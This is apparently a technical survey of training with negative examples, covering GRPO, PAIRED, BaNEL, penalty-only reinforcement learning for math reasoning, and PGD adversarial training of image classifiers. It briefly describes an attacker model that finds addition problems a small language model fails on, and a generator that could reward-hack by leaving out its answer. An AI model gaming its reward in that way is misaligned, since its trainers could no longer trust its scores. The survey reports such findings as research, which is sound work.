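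Many collections can be learned without negative examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that positive examples are enough for any finite collection. The alarm is one such case. A learner that sees only temperatures at which the alarm goes off can guess that the threshold is the lowest one so far. This guess will be right once the threshold itself appears, but the learner can't tell when that has happened.

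Whether a learner needs negative examples also depends on the task. In the same paper, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every countable collection of languages, a learner can eventually generate new, valid strings from positive examples alone. The generator can leave part of the language unused, so it doesn't need to find the exact boundary. The learner in Gold's problem must find that boundary, and positive examples can't reveal that it has wrongly included strings just outside.

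### Surprise depends on the failure rate

Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome with probability *q* as −log₂ *q* bits. If a model fails 1% of its tests, a failure carries 6.64 bits and a success carries 0.0145, so one failure is worth more than 450 successes by this measure. But the tester has to run about 100 tests to see one. The average per test is

$$0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

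If the model fails half of its tests, each outcome carries 1 bit of information. An adversary that raises the failure rate from 1% to 50% therefore makes the average test about 12 times as informative, even though each failure is less surprising. If the adversary raises the rate to 100%, the tests provide no information because the tester knows each outcome in advance.

When the adversary always wins, the information comes from where and how the model fails. If every altered digit fools a classifier, learning that the next one does too provides no information. The wrong label can still provide up to log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits, because there are nine wrong digits it could be. A GAN's discriminator can provide more detail because its gradient covers every pixel of a failed image.

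If the halving learner's surviving hypotheses are all equally likely, an answer's surprise depends only on the fraction of them it eliminates. An answer that leaves one hypothesis in eight had a probability of 1/8, so it carries 3 bits. In other cases, an answer can be surprising without eliminating any hypotheses. The label of each blurred photograph carries a full bit because nobody can predict it, but it rules out no hypotheses about how to recognise a cat.

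### When every attempt gets the same reward

The failure rate directly affects how language models learn from verifiable rewards. In group-based policy-gradient methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The simplest version weights each attempt in the update by its reward minus the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every weight is zero and the problem provides no gradient. Lee and Fanti (2025) point out in *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* that when the model never succeeds, such training turns into random search.

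Suppose the model makes 8 independent attempts and each has a probability *p* of success. All of them succeed with probability *p*⁸ and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, so the share of groups that contain both outcomes is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with both outcomes | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 57.0% | 0.47 bits |
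| 50% | 99.2% | 1 bit |
| 99% | 7.7% | 0.08 bits |

At a success rate of 1%, the trainer needs about 13 groups, or just over 100 attempts, to get one group that produces a gradient. Problems that the model nearly always solves are just as wasteful.

In a group with 7 successes and 1 failure, the average reward is 0.875, so the failure gets a weight of −0.875 and each success gets 0.125. With 1 success and 7 failures, the success gets 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The rarer outcome always has the larger weight in magnitude, so a failure has more influence than a success on an easy problem and less on a hard one.

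### Rewarding avoidable failures

An adversary that earns its reward from the model's failures has an incentive to set impossible tasks. If it designs mazes, it can simply wall off the goal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoided this with PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), which rewards the adversary for regret. Regret is the gap between the model's result on a task and the best result that was possible on it. For a model with parameters θ and a task *a*, it is

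$$L(\theta, a) - \min_{\theta'} L(\theta', a)$$

The second term is the loss that remains even with the best parameters for that task. In a maze with no path to the goal, the two terms are equal, so the adversary's reward is zero.

Finding the best possible result for every maze would be impractical. PAIRED estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist, which learns alongside the model that the trainers care about, the protagonist. Each round has four steps:

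1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and the walls.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update to increase the regret, and the protagonist updates to reduce it.

The adversary is rewarded only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist, so it gets nothing for a maze that both fail. Suppose quicker solutions score higher, and the protagonist fails in two mazes while the antagonist scores 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one. The adversary gets more reward for the short maze, so it tends to pick the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. As the protagonist improves, those mazes stop producing a reward, and the adversary has to build harder ones.

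Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes the agents had never seen. In a labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against an ordinary adversary and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. Each figure comes from 5 training runs with 10 attempts each, so 18% means 9 successes out of 50.

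The PAIRED experiments also included a simulated hopping robot that trained while an adversary applied forces to its joints. Once the ordinary adversary could use its full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if the players reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly play their best reply. But training may never reach that equilibrium, and the antagonist is only a stand-in for the best possible agent. If the protagonist and the antagonist both fail a solvable maze, the adversary gets no reward, just as with an impossible maze, so PAIRED can miss a weakness that they share.

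### Learning when every attempt fails

PAIRED needs at least one agent that can succeed. In drug discovery or mathematics, there may be none, and each test can be expensive. The method in *BaNEL* (Bayesian negative evidence learning), a preprint by Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025), tries to learn from failed attempts alone.

An obvious way to learn from failed outputs is to penalise them, making each one less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) that penalties can help a language model that also gets some answers right. But a penalty doesn't determine which outputs should become more likely instead. When Lee and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on penalties alone, it soon stopped producing anything useful.

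BaNEL trains a second model to imitate the failures and uses it as a filter:

1. The generator produces a batch of outputs, such as 250, and all of them fail the test.
2. The second model trains on these failures until it gives similar outputs a high probability.
3. The generator produces more candidates. For each one, the program divides its probability under the original generator by its probability under the failure model, and keeps those with the highest ratios.
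4. The program tests the survivors. If they fail too, they become training data for the next failure model, and the generator also trains on them.

In step 4, the generator learns to imitate failed outputs because they differ from the earlier failures and may be closer to a success. If the filter rejects 90% of the candidates without rejecting any successes, the success rate among the rest is 10 times as high. The filter can make errors and still help, as long as the candidates it rejects would have succeeded less often than average. But the failures must follow a pattern. A model of wrong guesses at a random password, for example, couldn't predict which string to try next.

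Lee and colleagues removed any successes from the training data and compared BaNEL with two methods that reward novel outputs. In one task, a generator trained only on handwritten 0s had to produce a 6 that exactly matched one of 50,000 target images. In another, an attacker model had to write addition problems that a small language model would get wrong. Each method could test 7,500 outputs. The table gives the best success rates reached during training, over 5 runs.

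| Task | Before training | Better of the two novelty methods, mean | BaNEL, mean | BaNEL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a 6 | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| Write a sum that the model gets wrong | 0.04% | 0.08% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| The same, without leading zeros | 0.04% | 0.06% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The success rate on the first task rose by an average factor of 13,500, but it is still so low that nobody would ever see a correct 6. The researchers could measure the gain only because they could compute the generator's probabilities exactly. The addition results are more useful because BaNEL found weaknesses that people could understand and exploit directly. Its successful attacks showed that the small model struggled with numbers that begin with zeros and with sums that carry a digit through many columns. Simple scripts based on these two patterns then fooled the model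 99.96% and 99.02% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also chose six school mathematics problems that a small language model solved between 1 and 30 times in 10,000 attempts. BaNEL did better than the stronger novelty method on four, matched it on one with about a sixth as many tests, and did worse on one. On one problem, they also tried making the model's answers more random, which takes much less computation, but this produced no clear improvement.

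These tests were partly artificial. At a success rate of 0.04%, 7,500 random attempts at the addition task would produce about 3 successes, which an ordinary method could have learned from if the researchers had not removed them. BaNEL also needs extra computation. With fewer than 10 passes over each batch of failures, it did worse than the better novelty method on the digit task. Its success rate often peaked during training and then fell, partly because the filter began to reject good outputs and partly because errors built up from round to round. The reported figures are the peaks, but someone who has never seen a success can't reliably tell when to stop training.

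## Penalising wrong answers compared with rewarding right ones

When a group contains both successes and failures, a policy-gradient update makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. To measure the two effects separately, Zhu and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems using only one at a time. Penalties alone worked about as well as standard methods and kept the models' answers more varied.

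### Splitting the reward in two

An automatic check gives each attempt a reward of +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. For a given problem, let π(*y*) be the probability that the model writes the solution *y*. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{right } y} \pi(y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{wrong } y} \pi(y)$$

Positive sample reinforcement uses only the first sum, which rewards right solutions, and negative sample reinforcement uses only the second, which penalises wrong ones.

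Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, a general model, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The models made 8 attempts at each problem. The researchers tested them on the MATH test problems and two American competitions, AMC23 and AIME 2025.

They scored the models by Pass@k. For each problem they sampled *n* solutions, counted the *c* right ones, and calculated the chance that a random choice of *k* solutions includes at least one of them:

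$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 1 of 4 solutions is right, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Pass@1 measures how often a single answer is right. Pass@256 is closer to the share of problems that the model can solve at all. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME, Pass@1 | AIME, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
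| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO, another standard method | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Rewards alone | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties alone | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

On MATH, penalties alone raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, and left Pass@256 unchanged. Rewards alone also raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points, so the model could no longer solve some problems it had sometimes solved before training. The AIME results at Pass@256 are weaker evidence because the test has 30 problems and the gap between penalties alone and GRPO is a single problem.

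Zhu and colleagues turned off Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Training with penalties alone then gave a Pass@1 of 94.0 on MATH, compared with 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the model without this training but with its reasoning mode on. At Pass@64, GRPO scored 98.2 and penalties alone scored 98.0. Training with rewards alone did not improve the model.

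### One token at a time

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only three candidates: A with a probability of 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. Token A leads to a wrong answer, while B and C lead to the right answer by different routes.

If the model samples A, it receives a penalty. The penalty lowers A's score in proportion to A's probability times one minus that probability. It raises every other token's score in proportion to A's probability times that token's own:

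- A: −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25
- B: +0.5 × 0.3 = +0.15
- C: +0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10

If the scores change by exactly these amounts, the probabilities become 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. Both correct tokens gain, and B gains more because the model already gave it a higher probability.

Now suppose the model samples B and receives a reward. B's score rises by 0.21, while A's falls by 0.15 and C's by 0.06. The probabilities become 0.44 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.19 for C. Token C has lost probability although it also leads to the right answer. The model is more likely to sample B again, and each further reward for B lowers C's probability further.

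This explains the fall in Pass@256. Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy dropped quickly with rewards alone and stayed close to its original level with penalties alone.

The difference comes from sampling only a few attempts. A reward for C would change the three scores by −0.10, −0.06 and +0.16. Adding this to the changes for B gives −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10, which is exactly the effect of penalising A. So if training could count every possible solution, rewards and penalties would produce the same update, because raising the total probability of right answers means lowering that of wrong ones. With only 8 attempts per problem, rewards favour the right solutions that were sampled and lower the scores of those that were not.

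### Why penalties need a good starting model

A penalty doesn't show which alternative is right. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.001. When the model is penalised for sampling A, the right token's score rises by 0.0005, while the score of another wrong token with a probability of 0.3 rises by 0.15. The model will probably make many other mistakes before it finds the right token.

Confident mistakes are also hard to correct, because reward-based updates are small when the model is nearly certain. The same effect protects the ordinary grammar in a wrong solution from being penalised heavily.

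Zhu and colleagues accept that penalties refine what a model already knows and do not teach it entirely new behavior. They tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before this training. Performance declined noticeably when they trained on penalties alone for hundreds of updates.

The remedy was to restore a small reward for right answers, scoring each one +0.1 and each wrong answer −1. This version reached 76.6 on MATH at Pass@1 and 96.7 at Pass@256, and its performance did not decline in longer runs.

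### Results on other models

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that penalties alone were much less reliable. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties alone gave about the same Pass@32 as DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Penalties alone and rewards alone each damaged the reasoning of a DeepSeek model that had already learned from long worked solutions.

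Training Qwen3-8B-Base with penalties alone produced unstable results and eventually garbled text. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones began to appear. With rewards alone, the model learned to guess answers without working through the problem.

The version with a small reward has held up better. *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compared it with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over five tests of mathematics, science and coding for Tang and colleagues, and over six mathematics tests for Lin and colleagues.

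| Study | Model | GRPO | Full penalty, small reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 45.3 |
| Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 47.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 61.9 |

Both papers use these two methods as baselines for their own, so the researchers had little reason to tune them carefully. The best balance between rewards and penalties is also unsettled. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues got the best results with rewards at half the weight of penalties, five times the ratio that Zhu and colleagues used.

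Even with the small reward, training can collapse. In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) show one run in which the number of fully solved problems fell sharply while wrong answers surged. Training was less stable when the penalty was larger relative to the reward. They link the collapse to groups in which every attempt fails, because a fixed penalty then lowers the probability of every attempt, with no correct one to reinforce. In their stable runs, the method scored 9.3 on AIME at Pass@1 and 50.0 at Pass@256, slightly below GRPO on both.

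Penalties on other properties of wrong answers can be just as disruptive. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), every tested penalty on the length of wrong answers, however small, led to collapse. One run without a length penalty also collapsed, so the penalty was not the only cause.

### Checks that can only reject

Penalties have a clearer advantage when a check can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. A program that fails a unit test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* that, on one set of programming problems, about 65% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. Rewarding every program that passed those tests would therefore mostly reward programs with bugs the tests missed.

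Their method penalises only the rejected answers. The penalty weakens as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model, so training doesn't keep lowering the probability of an answer the model almost never gives. The penalty is also weaker when fewer attempts at the same problem pass. If 2 of 8 pass, each penalty has a quarter of its full strength, and if none pass, it is zero.

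Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on programming, logic and mathematics using incomplete checks of this kind, then scored them against the true answers. For Qwen3-4B, average Pass@16 was 46.9 before training, 48.9 with GRPO, 50.7 with full penalties and a small reward, and 52.9 with their method. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 44.9, 48.3, 48.8 and 52.1, in the same order. Pass@16 doesn't measure how often a single answer is right, and it favours methods that keep answers varied.

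### Learning by imitating wrong solutions

Training a model to copy wrong solutions can also be useful. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base to reproduce 19,000 solutions with right final answers and, separately, 19,000 solutions to the same problems with wrong final answers. The second run rewarded wrong answers instead of penalising them.

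| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for comparison | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| Trained on right solutions | 52.75 | 39.42 |
| Trained on wrong solutions | 41.67 | 34.00 |

The wrong solutions produced about three quarters of the improvement that the right ones did. They came from a dataset of long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and many of their steps were sound. They included checks of earlier work, corrections and attempts at other approaches, which the model could learn even though the final answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that long worked solutions are useful, but gives little evidence about the value of the errors in them.

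It also exposes a weakness of ordinary penalties, which make every step of a failed solution less likely, including the good ones. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) reports that Deng and colleagues traced training collapse in search agents to the overlap between right and wrong attempts. The two shared many actions, so penalties for failures also suppressed correct behavior.

Several methods protect the good steps in a wrong solution from the full penalty. *Learning to Reason by Failing* reports that assigning credit or blame to each step of a wrong solution improved results about as much as using eight times as much synthetic data. Yang and colleagues used two other models to judge each step, then reduced or reversed the penalty on steps that both judged correct. Lin and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of each token in a wrong solution with those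 in right solutions, and penalised the token less if they were similar. Their method averaged 57.0 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 52.1 for the version with full penalties and a small reward.

Yang and colleagues also found a case where training only on right solutions made a model worse. They fine-tuned a DeepSeek model, which had already learned from many worked solutions, on its own right answers, and its score on AIME 2024 fell by 7.5 points. Every method they tried that also used the wrong answers did better.

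### Training a model to write convincing errors

In most of these experiments, the wrong answers are whatever mistakes the model happens to make. Many are obvious, and a model may learn little from avoiding them. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, instead trained a generator to write solutions that look right but end in a wrong answer. This turns chance failures into forced ones:

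1. A reward model learns to score solutions by comparing right ones with wrong ones.
2. The generator, which starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trains with GRPO on a reversed reward. A wrong answer earns 1 point, plus bonuses if the reward model and a separate judge model rate the reasoning highly. A right answer earns only a small bonus for clear reasoning, and a badly formatted solution loses a point.
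3. For each problem, the program pairs a right solution by the target model, the one to be improved, with a wrong solution by the generator.
4. The target model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the right solution more likely relative to the wrong one.

The penalty for bad formatting prevents reward hacking. Without it, the generator could count as "wrong" by leaving out its final answer. When Di and colleagues removed the format check, the target model's average score on the mathematics tests fell from 34.5 to 31.5, below the 33.3 it scored before any of this training.

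For comparison, they built the same kind of pairs with ordinary errors, which they collected by sampling solutions and keeping the wrong ones. All the target models had already trained with GRPO. The table gives the mean of seven test scores. (The averages in the paper are lower because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

| Target model | GRPO only | Plus ordinary errors | Plus convincing errors |
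|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

On all three models, convincing errors improved scores over GRPO alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, while ordinary errors lowered them. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but the scores don't support that. The figure matches the gap between the paper's averages for the 7B model and for a version trained to imitate wrong reasoning. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposed that method for improving performance on unfamiliar tasks.

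The 7B model's gain is also uneven. Its score on ARC, a set of science questions, rose from 85.7 to 90.4, while its score on GPQA, a harder science test, fell from 39.9 to 36.4. Without the ARC result, its average would have fallen slightly.

When another language model classified the errors, most of the ordinary ones were faults of logic, while the convincing ones more often relied on a false fact or a misstated theorem within otherwise coherent reasoning. The convincing errors also came from a specially trained generator, so their plausibility may not be the only reason for the better results.

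That generator is an adversary only in a limited sense. Its reward depends on whether its errors convince the reward model and the judge, not on whether the target model would make them. It also stays fixed while the target model learns, so the search for errors isn't repeated after each update. In the experiments on penalties, the errors come from the current model, but nobody searches for them.

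Penalties can improve a model that already assigns right answers a reasonable probability, and they are usually safer when combined with some reward for right answers. It remains open whether an adversary would make them more effective. A direct test would reward the adversary for generating errors that the target model is likely to make, retrain the adversary as the target improves, and compare the result with training on the same number of errors that arose by chance.

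## Training a classifier on perturbed inputs

Researchers have tested the full cycle of attack and retraining most thoroughly on image classifiers. Most current methods are based on the procedure that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, which takes several gradient steps to alter each image and trains only on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single step.

### Several steps of attack for each update

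For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel, so that the search starts at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now outside the budget, reset it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
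4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update the model's parameters to lower its loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent, or PGD. With Π for the projection, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, so it can range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 97. If brightening the pixel raises the loss at every step, the first five steps move it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth would take it to 109, so the projection resets it to 108, and it is still at 108 after the seventh.

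The loss has many peaks within the budget, so a gradient search could easily stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment doesn't rule out a few isolated, much higher peaks that a gradient search would miss.

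Step 5 also needs justifying, because the worst altered image changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies it for smooth losses by showing that the gradient computed at the worst image can also be used to lower the worst-case loss. Neural networks are not perfectly smooth, and PGD finds only an approximately worst image, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

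The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. It got 56.1% right under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The method worked much better on handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

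### What a linear classifier learns to ignore

A linear classifier shows exactly what this training changes. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the score be *w·x* + *b*. The margin is *y*(*w·x* + *b*), which is positive when the classifier is right. If the adversary adds δⱼ to input *j*, the margin changes by *y* *w*ⱼδⱼ. The lowest value this can take is −ε|*w*ⱼ|, when the adversary moves the input by the full ε against the sign of *y* *w*ⱼ. It can do this for every input at once, so the worst margin is

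$$y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

Adversarial training therefore minimises the logistic loss with this smaller margin:

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\varepsilon \textstyle\sum_j |w_j| - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)\Big)$$

(The version that Goodfellow and colleagues printed also multiplies the penalty by *y*, which is correct only for the positive class.)

To see which inputs are still worth using, suppose that input *j* averages +μⱼ in one class and −μⱼ in the other, that *b* is zero and that each weight has the helpful sign. The average margin under attack is then

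$$\sum_j |w_j|\,\big(|\mu_j| - \varepsilon\big)$$

Any input with an average signal smaller than ε lowers this sum. If the inputs vary independently, training pushes the weights of all such inputs to zero, even though each helps predict the label.

With one strong input (μ = 0.5), 100 weak inputs (μ = 0.015) and every weight equal to 1, the average margin is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. An attack with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lowers the margin by 101 × 8/255 ≈ 3.17, to −1.17, so the typical image is misclassified. A classifier that uses only the strong input has an average margin of 0.5, and the same attack lowers it only to 0.47. The weak inputs are a linear version of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

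The penalty resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of the same sum of absolute weights to the loss. But the adversarial penalty is inside the loss function, so its effect fades once the classifier is confidently correct even on perturbed inputs, while weight decay continues at full strength. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes the contrast geometrically, with adversarial training shifting the data relative to the loss and weight decay rescaling the loss. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained deep networks on digits, an adversarial budget of 0.25 worked well, but a weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with over 5% error on its training images. They also warn that if a model already fits its training data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

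### Progress from 2017 to 2024

Researchers compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack is usually harder to withstand than PGD. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones, and reported in July 2026 that the newest entry dated from 2024. This is why the best results in the table are from 2024.

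| Dataset and budget | Network | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best entry | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The three best entries all use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a robust network after training, so their robustness doesn't come from adversarial training alone. Even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of the images after changes that people can hardly see. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best network misclassifies more than half of the images changed this way.

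### The budget, the steps and the mix

A larger budget trains the model against stronger attacks but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for one single-step method at several budgets on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the network scored 89.02% on unaltered images and 76.14% under AutoAttack at that budget. At 4/255, the figures were 85.71% and 62.12%, and at 8/255 they were 79.81% and 42.43%.

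Multi-step training also becomes less effective at large budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network with ten-step training scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Mądry and colleagues note that an adversary who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform gray square. Too small a budget is also a problem. Their digit network lost accuracy sharply just beyond the budget it had trained on.

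Most of the computation depends on the number of steps. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. Seven steps of PGD add seven more, so the run takes about eight times as long. Single-step training needs only two gradients per batch and can come close to multi-step results. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on CIFAR-10 using the same small network. Two ten-step methods scored 47.74% and 49.46% under AutoAttack. Single-step training with a random start scored 42.80%, while an improved single-step method called GAT reached 47.68%.

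Trainers also choose how much weight to give unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave them half, and Mądry and colleagues gave them none. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on unaltered images and adds a penalty when the model's predictions for an image and its altered version differ. The size of the penalty sets the balance between the two. On RobustBench, a TRADES network scored 84.92% without an attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same design, scored 2.2 points higher without an attack and 9 points lower under AutoAttack.

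### More images and larger networks

Extra training images can improve both kinds of accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under a budget of 8/255. WideResNet-70-16 is a very large network with 70 layers, and PreActResNet-18 is a small one with 18. The results with generated images come from *RobustBench*, a later list by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

| Network | Extra training images | No attack | AutoAttack |
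|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Additional real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Generated images | 87.35% | 58.50% |

The first two networks come from the same 2020 study, so the difference between them is the clearest evidence for the value of data. The generated images came from a diffusion model and improved accuracy under attack about as much as real ones. The small network trained with them did slightly better than the very large network trained without extra images. Training methods also improved between the studies, so the images may not explain the whole difference. The pattern still fits Schmidt and colleagues' theoretical result that robust classifiers can need many more examples than ordinary ones.

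Adversarial training also needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that a small digit classifier that learned well from unaltered images could learn nothing useful from PGD attacks and ended up giving the same answer for every image. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 copies of each network design on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds. They then counted the training images that all 60 copies misclassified under attack when each copy was at its best. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a compact network, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network.

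### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a model's accuracy on test images often levels off. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images tends to peak partway through and then fall, even as accuracy on attacked training images continues to rise. Rice and colleagues reported this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Engineers can detect it only by attacking a set of held-out images at regular intervals, and the simplest remedy is to keep the version of the model from the peak. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already used attacked held-out images to decide when to stop training, because the error on ordinary held-out images barely moved late in training while the error on attacked ones continued to change.

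Lee and Chung trace robust overfitting to the images that every copy of a network gets wrong, which they call robustly unlearnable. A network that can't represent the feature that would identify such an image under attack can still lower its loss by memorising noise specific to that image. They prove that in a simplified two-layer network, this memorised noise eventually overpowers the useful features. They designed that network to be completely unable to represent the missing feature, and real networks may be less strictly limited.

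Lee and Chung also tested the explanation with distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities that a robust teacher network assigns. The student overfitted less when the teacher was a copy of itself saved at its peak, and more when the copy was saved at the end of training, after it had overfitted. Stronger teachers that weren't copies of the student gave mixed results. According to Lee and Chung, the best teachers are uncertain about the images the student can't learn, because a confident answer pushes the student towards memorising those images.

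Larger networks have far fewer of these images, which Lee and Chung take as evidence that the images themselves are sound. But the counts come from training images, and a larger network can also memorise more, so some images it appears to have learned could be mislabeled or ambiguous.

### The sudden collapse of single-step training

Single-step training can fail much more abruptly. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under a multi-step attack drops almost to zero, while accuracy on unaltered images stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The results of plain single-step training in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* show how little warning there is:

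| Budget | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% |

Among the networks trained with the four single-step methods tested at 8/255, the collapsed one also had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, so an engineer who looked only at that accuracy would have picked it.

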